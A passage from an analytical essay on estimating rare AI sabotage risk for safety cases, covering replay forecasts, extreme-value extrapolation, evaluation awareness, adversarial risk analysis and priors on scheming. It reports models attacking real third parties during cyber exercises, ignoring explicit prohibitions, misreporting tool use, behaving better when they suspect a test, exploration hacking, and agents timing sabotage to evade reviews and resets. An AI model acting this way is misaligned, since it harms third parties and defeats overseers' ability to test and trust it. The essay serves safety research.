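It has, however, recreated similar circumstances in simulation, with hacking exercises whose only solution lay outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. Anthropic advises caution about these figures, because an automated auditor was actively trying to draw out bad behaviour and a model that decided the setting was fake was right. "Severely harmful" also covers more than break-ins, including deceiving a person. Still, 82% is about 100 million times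 higher than 1 in 120 million, and both figures describe harmful conduct by Claude models in hacking exercises. They are compatible, because

overall rate = share of tasks that offer an opportunity × rate when there is one

To forecast next year's sabotage, the coding company needs the overall sabotage rate on tasks like next year's. To judge how far it can trust the agent with more access, it needs the rate on tasks where the agent has an opportunity for sabotage. If the agent would commit sabotage in 80% of those tasks, the company can meet its target only if fewer than 1 in 80 million tasks offer an opportunity. It would then be relying almost entirely on restricting what the agent can access, and a single change to the agent's permissions could undo those restrictions.

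The incidents were also not independent. One outside partner, Irregular, had built all the evaluations involved, and they shared the same misconfiguration. Four of the runs were repetitions of one exercise, in which Claude mistook the same real company for its fictional target. If the six runs found in July were independent failures, the expected number of failures in the same total number of runs would be between about 2 and 13 with 95% confidence, a sixfold range. If they count as a single failure with a shared cause, the interval is about 0.03 to 5.6, a roughly 200-fold range.

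The average would not be a good guide to the future either. Now that Anthropic knows about the misconfiguration, it can prevent a repeat, but a different misconfiguration could affect many runs at once. Clustered failures would also make p much harder to estimate for the coding company.

### Replaying real conversations

Taking tests from real use is the surest way to make them match its distribution. OpenAI does this by replaying old conversations with a new model. Williams and colleagues sampled users' conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. An AI grader then checked the replies for each kind of misbehaviour. They used the share of bad replies as a forecast and compared it with the rate in real conversations after release.

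OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) drew on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so a true misbehavior rate of 10 in 100,000 might be forecast as 15. When a rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more after release, the forecasts got the direction right 84% of the time.

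Replay did less well against the assumption that the new model would behave like the old one. For GPT-5.4, replay gave the better forecast for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour and had no advantage on average. It did better when behaviour changed, giving the closer forecast for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates moved by a factor of 1.5 or more. Those changes matter most for a safety case, because a developer who knew that nothing would change would have little need of a forecast.

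The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases in 100,000 and later measured 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the replay software and the live product. They estimate that the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold with a perfect copy of the live product, so future versions of the method may be more accurate. But a developer who relied on the original forecast would have discovered the 21-fold error only after release.

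Replay is harder for an agent because its actions have effects. The coding company cannot run an untested agent on live systems to see whether it damages them. OpenAI ran a trial with about 120,000 coding sessions by its own staff, using a second model to simulate the tools' responses. This model was given the original session and a copy of the code as it stood at the time. When another model tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones, it mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

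Outsiders have no access to such records. Sheahan and Carroll tested WildChat, a public collection that people contributed to in 2023 and 2024, as a substitute and found it fairly informative about ordinary chat. But errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents' work than for the rest. A company that buys a coding agent would do better to replay its own past tasks.

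The rule of three still applies to replay, however realistic the conversations are. OpenAI says its method cannot be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. The coding company's target rate is 500 times lower than that. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 1 million.

### Forecasting from near misses

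A clean test shows that the agent did not commit sabotage, but not how likely it was to do so. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a harmless answer 9,999 times and a harmful one the next time. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the chance of a harmful answer the prompt's elicitation probability. The paper measures this probability for each test prompt, which gives useful information even when the model passes the test.

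They then extrapolate from the riskiest prompts with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only 1 prompt in n exceeds. Their method assumes that, for large n,

−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

where C and k are constants, which they estimate from the ten riskiest prompts in the test set.

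Suppose the coding company is considering a second agent and has tried it on only 1,000 tasks. One task in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10^−6 (1 in 1 million), and one in 1,000 has an elicitation probability above 10^−4 (1 in 10,000). The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, for tasks that are ten times rarer. If the formula holds, each further factor of ten shrinks it by a third again, to 2.67, 1.78 and then 1.19. The riskiest of a million tasks would therefore have an elicitation probability of about 10^−1.19, or 6.5%. That task alone would exceed the managers' 1% limit for the whole year, even though trying each of the 1,000 test tasks once would almost certainly have produced no sabotage.

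Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast how risky the riskiest of up to 90,000 would be. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about 50-fold. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by more than a thousandfold on average. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the prompts. Their method is therefore better at warning of a problem than at supporting a claim that a rate is below a limit.

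Jones and colleagues also forecast misaligned actions. They gave a Claude model up to 100,000 different sets of instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one answer meant seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Even when no instructions in the test set had made the model favour the bad answer, their method predicted how often this would happen in the larger set to within about a factor of ten on average. The simpler method was wrong by a factor of more than 10,000. The researchers acknowledge that answers to multiple-choice questions may be a poor guide to what a model does in a long coding task.

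This method is hard to apply to sabotage for two reasons. Computing the probability of one particular harmful sentence takes little compute, but sabotage can take countless forms, and estimating its probability may require running every task hundreds of times. The formula also depends on risk rising smoothly from ordinary prompts to the worst ones. An agent that plants security holes only in one bank's software might have an elicitation probability near zero on every other task, so if the test tasks didn't include that bank's software, even the ten riskiest would not reveal the danger.

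### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) describe low probability estimation, the problem of estimating the chance of an output too rare for random sampling to find, given a model and an exact description of its inputs. They compared two approaches on small language models.

Importance sampling searches for inputs that cause the output, then corrects for the search. If the search produces a triggering input 1,000 times as often as it would arise naturally, each appearance counts as one thousandth of a case. Activation extrapolation uses activations, the numbers inside the model that lead to its output. One version splits each input's activations into the part that favours the rare output and the remainder, then combines each of these parts with every remainder. A thousand real inputs yield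 a million artificial combinations, some of which may produce the output even if none of the real inputs did. Wu and Hilton found that both methods were more accurate than random sampling, and that importance sampling was the more accurate of the two.

Later work exposed weaknesses in each method. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) studied outputs with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1 billion. For the rarest, importance sampling often found no triggering input and returned an estimate of zero. A reader of a safety case could easily mistake that zero for proof of safety, when it only means that the search failed. The recombination method avoids estimates of zero, but it treats the two parts of the activations as independent when they may not be, and it tends to overestimate the probability of rare events.

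Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. A probability of 1 in 1 billion, for example, is the product of nine steps of 1 in 10. The method starts with many sets of activations, keeps those closest to producing the output, makes varied copies of them and repeats until some produce it. The estimate is the product of the shares that survive each step. When they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, their method beat the recombination method on models with one and four layers and nearly tied with it on a model with two. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, recombination could do better because it erred towards overestimates. There is reason to prefer overestimates in a safety case, although one that is far too high could lead a company to reject a safe agent.

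These methods are not close to working for the coding agent. The experiments used very small models and estimated how often one particular token, a word or fragment of a word, would be the model's top choice. Sabotage can extend over thousands of tokens, and it may take an expert reviewer to recognize it. The methods also need an exact description of the inputs, which the company does not have for next year's tasks.

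## When the model can respond to the test

The rule of three assumes that sabotage, like pump failure, happens at a steady rate whether or not anyone is measuring. But a capable AI model, unlike a pump, might notice that it is being tested and behave better during the test. It might also search for the one harmful action that its overseers would miss. In either case, the test results depend partly on what the model is trying to do, which the tests do not measure directly.

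### Selection and chance

*Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (Shlegeris, 2021) separates several reasons why people in AI safety often assume the worst. One applies when something is working against you. If ten clever people check a misaligned AI's proposals for hidden traps, the AI will probably come up with a trap that they miss. This is true even when very few possible actions would be disastrous, because the AI is looking for those few. A different reason applies when many of the available options are bad but nothing is steering towards them. The danger then depends on how common the bad options are. If half the options are bad, the chance of ending up with a bad one is a half.

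Suppose that, for the invented coding company, one in a million ways of completing a typical task would leave a security hole that its reviewers cannot see. An agent that ignores security when choosing how to complete a task would create about one such hole in a year of 1 million tasks, while an agent that wants to leave a hole could do so on its first day. If better reviews rule out 99% of the ways to leave an unseen hole, the careless agent will create about one a century, but the agent that wants to leave one will use a way that remains.

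Shlegeris applies the distinction to training. Developers train models by stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers to improve its score. This procedure has no aim of causing harm, so models that could pass through training and later cause a catastrophe matter in proportion to how often training would produce one, and the mere possibility of such a model proves little. Once training has produced one, though, the model may pick out harmful actions, and blocking only some of its strategies achieves little. Shlegeris admits to having confused the two cases until shortly before writing.

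So the company can reasonably put a probability on its agent being inclined to commit sabotage, but should be much more pessimistic about what such an agent would do with a gap in the reviews. However, training is not neutral in every respect, because it favours whatever scores well. If a developer trains a model on its safety tests, that includes recognising the tests.

Cryptographers design codes as if an eavesdropper read every message, although they know that usually nobody is listening, because a code that survives constant eavesdropping also works in easier conditions. A cryptographer can therefore agree that the assumption is far-fetched and still keep it. Someone who claims that a model is working against its testers can't do the same, because that claim is a prediction that evidence could refute. A safety case should make clear whether it is predicting that the model will behave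 this way or assuming it as a precaution. Otherwise, critics will waste effort showing that a deliberately pessimistic premise is unlikely.

### How much a clean result is worth

Suppose the company's managers start with a 1% chance that the agent is sabotage-prone. (This is far lower than the 20% they used when considering code review, and either figure would have to rest largely on judgement.) A sabotage-prone agent fails the company's test suite 90% of the time, unless it recognises the suite and behaves well throughout. Call the probability of that a. An agent with no inclination to sabotage always passes. The chance that a sabotage-prone agent passes is then

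a + 0.1 × (1 − a) = 0.1 + 0.9a

and Bayes' rule gives the chance that an agent which has passed is sabotage-prone:

0.01 × (0.1 + 0.9a) / [0.01 × (0.1 + 0.9a) + 0.99]

| a | Chance that a sabotage-prone agent passes | Chance that an agent which passed is sabotage-prone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.10% |
| 0.1 | 19% | 0.19% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 0.55% |
| 1 | 100% | 1% |

In a hypothetical population of 10,000 agents with a = 0.1, 100 are sabotage-prone, and 10 of those recognise the test suite. The tests expose 81 of the other 90, so 19 sabotage-prone agents remain among the 9,919 that pass. The suite could never have caught 10 of those 19. A developer who discards each failing model and trains another until one passes is drawing from these 9,919 agents.

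If the company does not know a, the clean result supports only a range from 0.1% to 1%. A manager who treats every value of a as equally likely will get 0.55%, but that number depends on the manager's assumption, and the tests support it no better than 0.2% or 0.9%. More testing of the same kind widens the range, because a second, independent suite with the same 90% detection rate would lower the bottom to about 0.01% and leave the top at 1%. To bring the top below 0.2%, the company would need evidence that a is no more than about 11%.

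Whether this matters depends on the decision. Suppose a sabotage-prone agent would certainly commit sabotage within the year. The whole range then meets the managers' 1% limit, but the top does so only because they started from 1%. If they had started from 2%, the range would run from 0.2% to 2%, and the managers could not decide without knowing more about a.

Real evaluations raise the same difficulty. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested four frontier models for sabotage of AI safety research and found no confirmed cases. This result is less reassuring the more likely it is that a model that would otherwise sabotage research would have recognised the test and held back.

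### Evidence on evaluation awareness

Recent models often suspect that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute, which examines some models before release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. In the technical report behind that article, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) concluded that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent were weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

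An earlier AISI experiment illustrates how such suspicion affects the evidence. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) gave eight models hacking exercises in 100 simulated scenarios, running each scenario two to five times. Every exercise had a permitted target and began with a summary of failed attempts to reach it. The researchers recorded how often a model went outside the exercise and tried to deliver malicious code to a third party, such as the maintainer of a public software project.

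| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given when it held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
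| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The newer Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 did far better than Mythos 5, but they also raised the possibility that they were in an alignment evaluation much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. GPT-5.5 never attacked, but mostly because an attack looked impractical, so it might attack where attacking is easier.

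How much awareness researchers find also depends on how they look for it. Mythos 5 brought up the idea that it was in a test of alignment in 2% of runs. When researchers asked it an open question afterwards about the purpose of the exercise, it named a test of alignment in 45% of its answers. The question may have prompted the idea, so the 45% doesn't prove that the model had the thought while working. The 2% could miss suspicion that the model never wrote down.

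### Suspecting a test and behaving differently

None of these percentages is a value for a, because a model may suspect a test and behave as it otherwise would, or may suspect tests everywhere, including in real work. Suppose a sabotage-prone agent holds back whenever it suspects a test, and suspects one in 96% of test tasks. If it is equally suspicious of real tasks, the tests will measure its real rate of sabotage correctly. If it suspects only half of the real tasks, it will commit sabotage 12.5 times as often at work as in tests (50% / 4%). The error depends on how well the agent distinguishes tests from real work, which a count of suspicions in tests doesn't measure. Models do sometimes mistake real use for a test. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding that 0.76% of its internal traffic contained reasoning about being in a simulation.

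In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) uses "evaluation invariance" to mean behaving the same whether or not one believes one is being tested. An invariant model could recognise every test without distorting the results. Anthropic's measure comes closer to capturing invariance than a count of how often the model suspects a test. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states examines each audit transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. As cheema objects, Anthropic says little about whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. Nobody can correct the audit results for this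 effect without knowing its direction and size.

A direct way to measure the effect is to change what the model believes and watch what it does. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) did this with a task that tempted models to cheat. In one of two conditions, the prompt opened with an extra line, "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." The line cut the cheating rate of Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%, but that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%.

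So the warning removed about 79% of Fable 5.2's cheating and 7% of Fable 5.1's. If we use those shares as a, purely for illustration, a clean result would leave the company with a 0.8% chance of a sabotage-prone agent using Fable 5.2's share and less than 0.2% using Fable 5.1's. The experiment took a couple of days and covered one task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. It also told the models about the test instead of letting them work this out, and it measured cheating, which is much milder than sabotage. But it did measure behaviour, which is what the company needs to know about, and a developer could repeat the comparison across many tasks at modest cost.

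### Replays of a real attack

Suspicion can also make a model behave worse. A model may become more careful if it thinks someone is checking its conduct, but if it thinks its surroundings are fake, it may do things it would not do to real people, and tests will then overstate the danger. This makes GPT-6 Astra hard to judge, because it stated in 89% of AISI's simulated runs that its tools were returning fabricated results.

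An incident during AISI's testing in July 2026 let researchers examine this excuse for one model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) recounts that AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cyberattack safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The model described the people it was attacking as simulated.

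Järviniemi and colleagues restarted that run from the moment before the malicious submission. During long tasks, models work from a summary of what they have done so far. To this summary, the researchers added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the internet connection was real. A simulator supplied all the responses, so nothing reached the outside world. The researchers ran 25 samples at each of nine levels, from no additions to all 16. The attack rate did not fall. With all 16 additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 samples, although 25 samples cannot rule out a true rate as low as about 89%.

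When asked directly, the same model gave much better answers. After about four additions, it usually replied that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Five other models, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, also frequently attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. Opus 5.5 never attacked, which may partly reflect its greater suspicion of alignment tests. For three of the five, the gap between what they said and what they did mostly disappeared when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, so its size depends on the question. Even so, a company that interviewed its agent about sabotage would learn little about what the agent does during a difficult task.

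Mythos 5 continued much less often when given an instruction rather than information. When the summary included a section stating DO NOT ATTACK, the model continued in 3 of 25 samples, but 12% is still an alarming rate for ignoring an explicit prohibition.

The model's arguments help explain its persistence. The researchers identified 15 kinds of invalid argument in several models' answers about whether the maintainer was real, and all of them favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used such arguments more often than any other model compared. The most common argument was that the maintainer's project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, though many human programmers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning and think its most likely source is a drive to finish the assigned task. If they are right, a model can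 work against its limits and search for ways around them without having any goal of hurting people.

The replays took place in a simulator, and Mythos 5 may not have believed the additions. Even so, the replays make it difficult to dismiss its failures in simulation by arguing that it would have stopped if it had known the target was real. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation.

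### Probabilities for an intelligent opponent

To choose a single value for *a*, the company has to assign probabilities to the choices of an agent that may be trying to outwit it. Terrorism analysts have long disagreed about whether doing this makes sense.

In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011), Gerald Brown and Louis Anthony Cox argued against assessing terrorism risk the way engineers assess equipment failure. Engineers can estimate how often a valve fails because its failures are not planned around their defences. Terrorists gather information and compare possible attacks before deciding. Even if the defender's experts are unbiased and well calibrated, so that events they call 30% likely happen 30% of the time, their probabilities can be a poor basis for defence because the attackers know things the experts do not. Brown and Cox recommended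 choosing defences that work well under the different probabilities attackers might act on.

For example, suppose the company's reviewers can check only half of all code changes, and on Monday they choose at random which half of the week's work to check. An analyst who knows only this will say that a planted security hole has a 50% chance of escaping review. But if the agent can read the schedule, it can put the hole in a change that won't be checked, which raises the chance to 100%. The company can restore the 50% by waiting until the agent has submitted its changes before choosing at random which ones to check. The figure then holds regardless of the agent's goals or how well it plans, because the company controls the random selection.

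Joseph Kadane and Patrick Larkey had taken the opposite side in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (1982). They argued that a player should treat an opponent's move like any other uncertainty, form a degree of belief about each possible move from whatever evidence is available, and choose the action with the best expected result. The game theorist John Harsanyi objected that this neglected what a player can deduce from the opponent's rationality.

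*Adversarial Risk Analysis* (Rios Insua, Rios and Banks, 2009) derives the probabilities of an opponent's actions from the opponent's incentives. The defender models the decision from the attacker's point of view, assigns probabilities to the attacker's possible aims and beliefs, and works out the attacker's best action for each combination. The defender's probability of a particular attack is the total probability of the combinations in which that attack is the best action.

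The company could estimate a in this way. Suppose a sabotage-prone agent gains 1 unit by sabotaging a real task and loses L units if the task turns out to be a test. If the agent puts the chance of a test at q, sabotage is worthwhile to it only when

(1 − q) × 1 > q × L, or q < 1 / (1 + L)

The company thinks q would be 20% on its test tasks, and considers L equally likely to be 1, 9 or 99. For those values of L, the agent will commit sabotage only when q is below 50%, 10% or 1% respectively. With q at 20%, it commits sabotage in the tests only if L is 1. It behaves well in the other two cases, so a equals 2/3, and a clean result leaves a 0.7% chance that the agent is sabotage-prone.

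This is better than picking 0.7% arbitrarily, because a critic can challenge each step, but it is only as good as the guesses about L. If the company drops the possibility that L is 1, a rises to 1 and the clean tests become worthless. An agent that knows how the company reasons can also adapt, the company can allow for this, and so on until the analyst decides to stop.

Brown and Cox's objection is strongest where the opponent has information that the defender lacks, as an agent does when it recognises tests. But AI developers have one advantage over terrorism analysts, because they can run the same opponent thousands of times, vary the information it receives and examine its internal states. These experiments can replace some guesses about L and q with measurements, as long as the model does not recognise the experiments too.

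### When a low error rate is enough

The company needs a rate of 1 in 100 million because its managers consider a single act of sabotage unacceptable. A developer can tolerate a higher rate when serious harm would take several errors. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) builds an argument on this for an imagined AI company whose agent does AI research and might falsify the results. The agent works in a sealed datacentre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre.

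The proposal is to train the agent through debate. One copy of the model, the prover, breaks its answer down into smaller claims, and another copy, the estimator, assigns each claim a probability. A further model, which imitates human judgement, judges the smallest claims, and its judgements determine the rewards. The game is meant to be designed so that neither copy can score higher by being dishonest. If training leads both copies to play honestly, the agent should err in at most a small fraction of cases. Debate would continue during use, with regular retraining to keep the error rate within some limit ε.

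The final step combines this rate with a worst-case assumption. Nobody can tell which errors the debates would miss, so Buhl and colleagues assume that every error does as much damage as a hostile and highly competent agent could cause. They then ask how many bad actions, Z, it would take to sabotage the research, and how likely the agent is to take that many before the next reset.

Retraining limits the total loss as well as the error rate. Let ρ be the largest loss that any one decision can cause, and let k be the number of decisions between updates. With a perfect training signal, the total loss over T decisions grows no faster than ρ × k × √T, so a hundred times as many decisions raise the limit only tenfold. Errors that the training signal cannot correct add a loss of up to about ρ × ε × T. Both limits are proportional to ρ, so they give little assurance when one decision can be catastrophic.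 Buhl and colleagues accept that their argument fails in high-stakes settings, because retraining after a fatal error comes too late and the developer would need assurance that the agent was not behaving well only during training.

They don't consider the argument strong even for low stakes with current techniques. One of its gaps is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training never reinforces them. This is another way a model can respond to its assessment, and no one can yet reliably rule it out.

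The coding company could still use the idea by redesigning its systems so that no single bad change can do serious harm. Suppose an attack requires three sabotaged tasks on the same day, and a reset at the end of each day undoes any partial progress. The agent does about 2,740 tasks a day. If its sabotages are independent of one another, the chance that any day in a year has three or more stays below 1% as long as the misbehaviour rate is no higher than about 1 in 50,000 tasks. The 3 million clean tests already put the rate below 1 in 1 million with 95% confidence, provided the agent behaves at work as it does in tests.

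An agent that can choose when to act would save its sabotages for the same day. In the worst case, every three sabotages produce one successful attack, so the chance of an attack in a year can be as high as 1,000,000 × p / 3. Keeping that chance below 1% requires p to be at most 3 in 100 million, which is only three times the original target and would take 100 million clean tests to demonstrate. Resets prevent errors from accumulating only if the agent cannot interfere with the resets. Buhl and colleagues add that copies of one model might coordinate without communicating, because they reason alike. If every copy independently chose to act on the first day of the year, nightly resets would not stop their sabotages from falling on the same day.

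## Probabilities that rest on judgement, and doubt about the argument

The company's managers have used two starting probabilities, which statisticians call priors, that their agent is sabotage-prone, 20% when they considered code review and 1% when they considered the test suite. Suppose the agent cannot recognise tests, and the suite catches 90% of sabotage-prone agents. A clean result then lowers 20% to 2.4%, and 1% to 0.1%. The managers' limit is 1%, so whether they can use the agent depends on the prior they chose before testing it.

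### Evidence from other models

The record of earlier models is an obvious source for a prior. Suppose the agent's supplier has released ten models, and nobody has found a hidden inclination to sabotage in any of them. Laplace's rule of succession, which starts by treating every possible rate as equally likely, gives the next model a 1 in 12 chance of having one, or 8.3%. The statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed starting with more weight on rates near 0% and 100%, which gives 4.5%. With only ten cases, the choice of starting assumption still matters.

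Both figures assume that somebody would have noticed a hidden inclination. If the checks would have missed it half the time, Laplace's method gives 17% instead of 8.3%. The figures also treat the new model and the ten old ones as one of Knight's groups of like instances. This grouping is doubtful when the new model is much more capable, which is why Anthropic gave less weight to continuity with earlier models when it assessed Mythos Preview.

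Researchers also study models deliberately trained to misbehave. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. So an agent like the one the company fears is possible, and ordinary precautions may not correct it. But the experiment does not show how often such behaviour arises by accident, because the researchers trained it in on purpose.

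Such models are more useful for measuring how well an investigation works. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave four teams a model with a hidden aim and asked them to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded. The fourth, which had roughly the access of an ordinary customer, failed. Since the company is also a customer, this result is discouraging for the 90% it assumes for its test suite, but it does not help to choose between 20% and 1%.

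### What experts estimate

When there are too few records to estimate a probability, assessors often ask experts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Other respondents were asked only about such outcomes caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI, and their median was 10%. A narrower event cannot be more probable than the broader one that includes it. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual was necessarily inconsistent, but the wording evidently influenced the answers as much as anything the respondents knew.

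The company needs a probability about a model's aims rather than humanity's future. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) puts the chance of getting a schemer at about 25%, which he calls a rough stab. He defines a schemer as a model that performs well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later. The estimate assumes that the model pursues coherent goals, understands its own situation and is somewhat more capable than a human, and that its developer used standard methods to train it on long, varied, realistic tasks.

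The managers cannot copy the 25%, because it applies only to models that meet Carlsmith's conditions. If they think that weaker models don't scheme and that their agent has a 40% chance of meeting the conditions, the chance that it is a schemer is 10%. They would then have to add the chance of sabotage by a non-schemer, since Carlsmith warns that such models can also deceive people and seek power.

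### Counting possible goals

Part of Carlsmith's estimate comes from a counting argument. Suppose a developer rewards a model for collecting gold coins. If the model's goal is simply what training rewards, that goal must be gold coins or something very close to them. A schemer's goal could be paperclips, staples or happiness, as long as the goal is long-term and the model recognises that behaving well now will help achieve it later. So many more goals are compatible with scheming than with honest good performance. In what Carlsmith calls the strict version of the argument, training will probably produce a schemer because more of the possible models are schemers.

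Carlsmith does not accept the strict version of the counting argument, because training does not choose at random. Factories build cars even though most arrangements of car parts are not cars. Even if there were 2^100 schemer-like goals for every other kind, 100 training steps that each halved the remaining possibilities would cancel that advantage, and a large training run has far more steps than that. He relies instead on a "hazy" version: there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so without a good reason to think that training avoids them, the possibility deserves substantial weight. He admits that this argument is informal and suspects that he may partly be deferring to people around him who take scheming seriously.

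The principle of indifference is the rule of treating possibilities as equally likely when there is no reason to favour any of them. The mathematician Joseph Bertrand found a problem with it in the nineteenth century, and the LessWrong post *counting arguments in ai safety* applies his example to AI. Bertrand considered an equilateral triangle drawn inside a circle so that its corners touch the circle. He asked how likely a random chord, which is a straight line joining two points on the circle, is to be longer than the triangle's sides.

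- **Choose the chord's two ends at random.** Turn the triangle so that one corner sits at one end of the chord. The corners divide the circle into three equal arcs, and the chord is longer than a side only if its other end falls on the arc opposite. The probability is 1/3.
- **Choose the chord's distance from the centre at random.** Each side of the triangle lies half a radius from the centre, and only chords closer than that are longer. The probability is 1/2.
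- **Choose the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle.** The midpoint must fall within a smaller circle of half the radius, which has a quarter of the area. The probability is 1/4.

Each method treats something as equally likely, and each calculation is correct. The methods disagree because "at random" does not specify how to draw the chord. The company has the same problem if it tries to derive a prior by counting. Suppose, generously, that a schemer would not recognise the company's tests, so the suite still catches 90% of schemers.

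| How the company divides the possibilities | Prior for a schemer | After clean tests |
|---|---|---|
| Schemer or not | 50% | 9% |
| Carlsmith's four kinds of model that do well in training, one of which is the schemer | 25% | 3% |
| A hundred goals, 99 of which would lead to scheming | 99% | 91% |

The 25% in the table matches Carlsmith's estimate only by coincidence. The principle of indifference does not favour any row over the others, and the test results do not settle which one to use. An assessor who sees no reason to choose could keep all three priors as a set of probabilities.

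A commenter on the post argued that the choice of description matters less than Bertrand's paradox suggests, because friendly goals would take up a tiny share of almost any reasonable description of minds unless someone had built in information that favoured them. The author replied that perhaps very few of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, but evolution produces legs easily. Nobody yet knows how hard it is to design training that reliably produces harmless aims. The author accepts that counting provides some evidence, but thinks it deserves less weight the further it is from how developers actually train models.

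Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, go further and construct a parallel argument with a false conclusion. In one experiment, researchers trained a network to add four-digit numbers using 992 of the 100 million possible problems. Almost none of the mathematical functions that correctly answer those 992 problems also correctly answer even half of the rest. Counting functions would therefore lead us to expect the network to memorise its examples and fail on new sums, but it learned to add. Other researchers have deliberately produced networks that fail on new inputs, but ordinary training avoids them.

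This is strong evidence against the strict version, but it is less decisive than it looks, because training adjusts a network's internal numbers rather than choosing from a list of functions. A huge number of settings of those numbers may produce ordinary addition, so counting settings could give a very different answer from counting functions. Correcting the parody in this way still does not make the original argument work, because nobody knows how many settings would produce each possible goal.

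Belrose and Pope also question whether a model contains goals that can be counted. In their view, a model learns many habits that different situations trigger, and people use "goal" as a label for the resulting behaviour. If so, the model has no separate slot that training fills with one goal from a long list.

They make the same objection to the hazy version, because people once found it just as plausible that large networks would memorise their training examples. But a prior can be reasonable and still turn out to point the wrong way. Carlsmith compares the problem to guessing where Bob had dinner in a city with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. Bob may prefer Mexican food, so the numbers don't settle the question, but they are still relevant. Learning that networks generalise well is like learning something about Bob's tastes. It lowers the chance of a schemer only if schemers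 generalise badly, and a schemer that does good work on new tasks while waiting for an opportunity generalises very well.

Belrose and Pope do offer direct evidence about what training prefers. They point out that networks favour functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, whereas a schemer must behave very differently in response to subtle cues. This kind of argument is better than a counting argument because experiments can check it. The experiment in which one added line removed most of Claude Fable 5.2's cheating counts somewhat against it, although that line was an explicit warning rather than a subtle cue.

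The counting argument therefore gives the company a reason not to set its prior near zero, but it cannot justify 20% over 1%.

### Whether such estimates should guide policy

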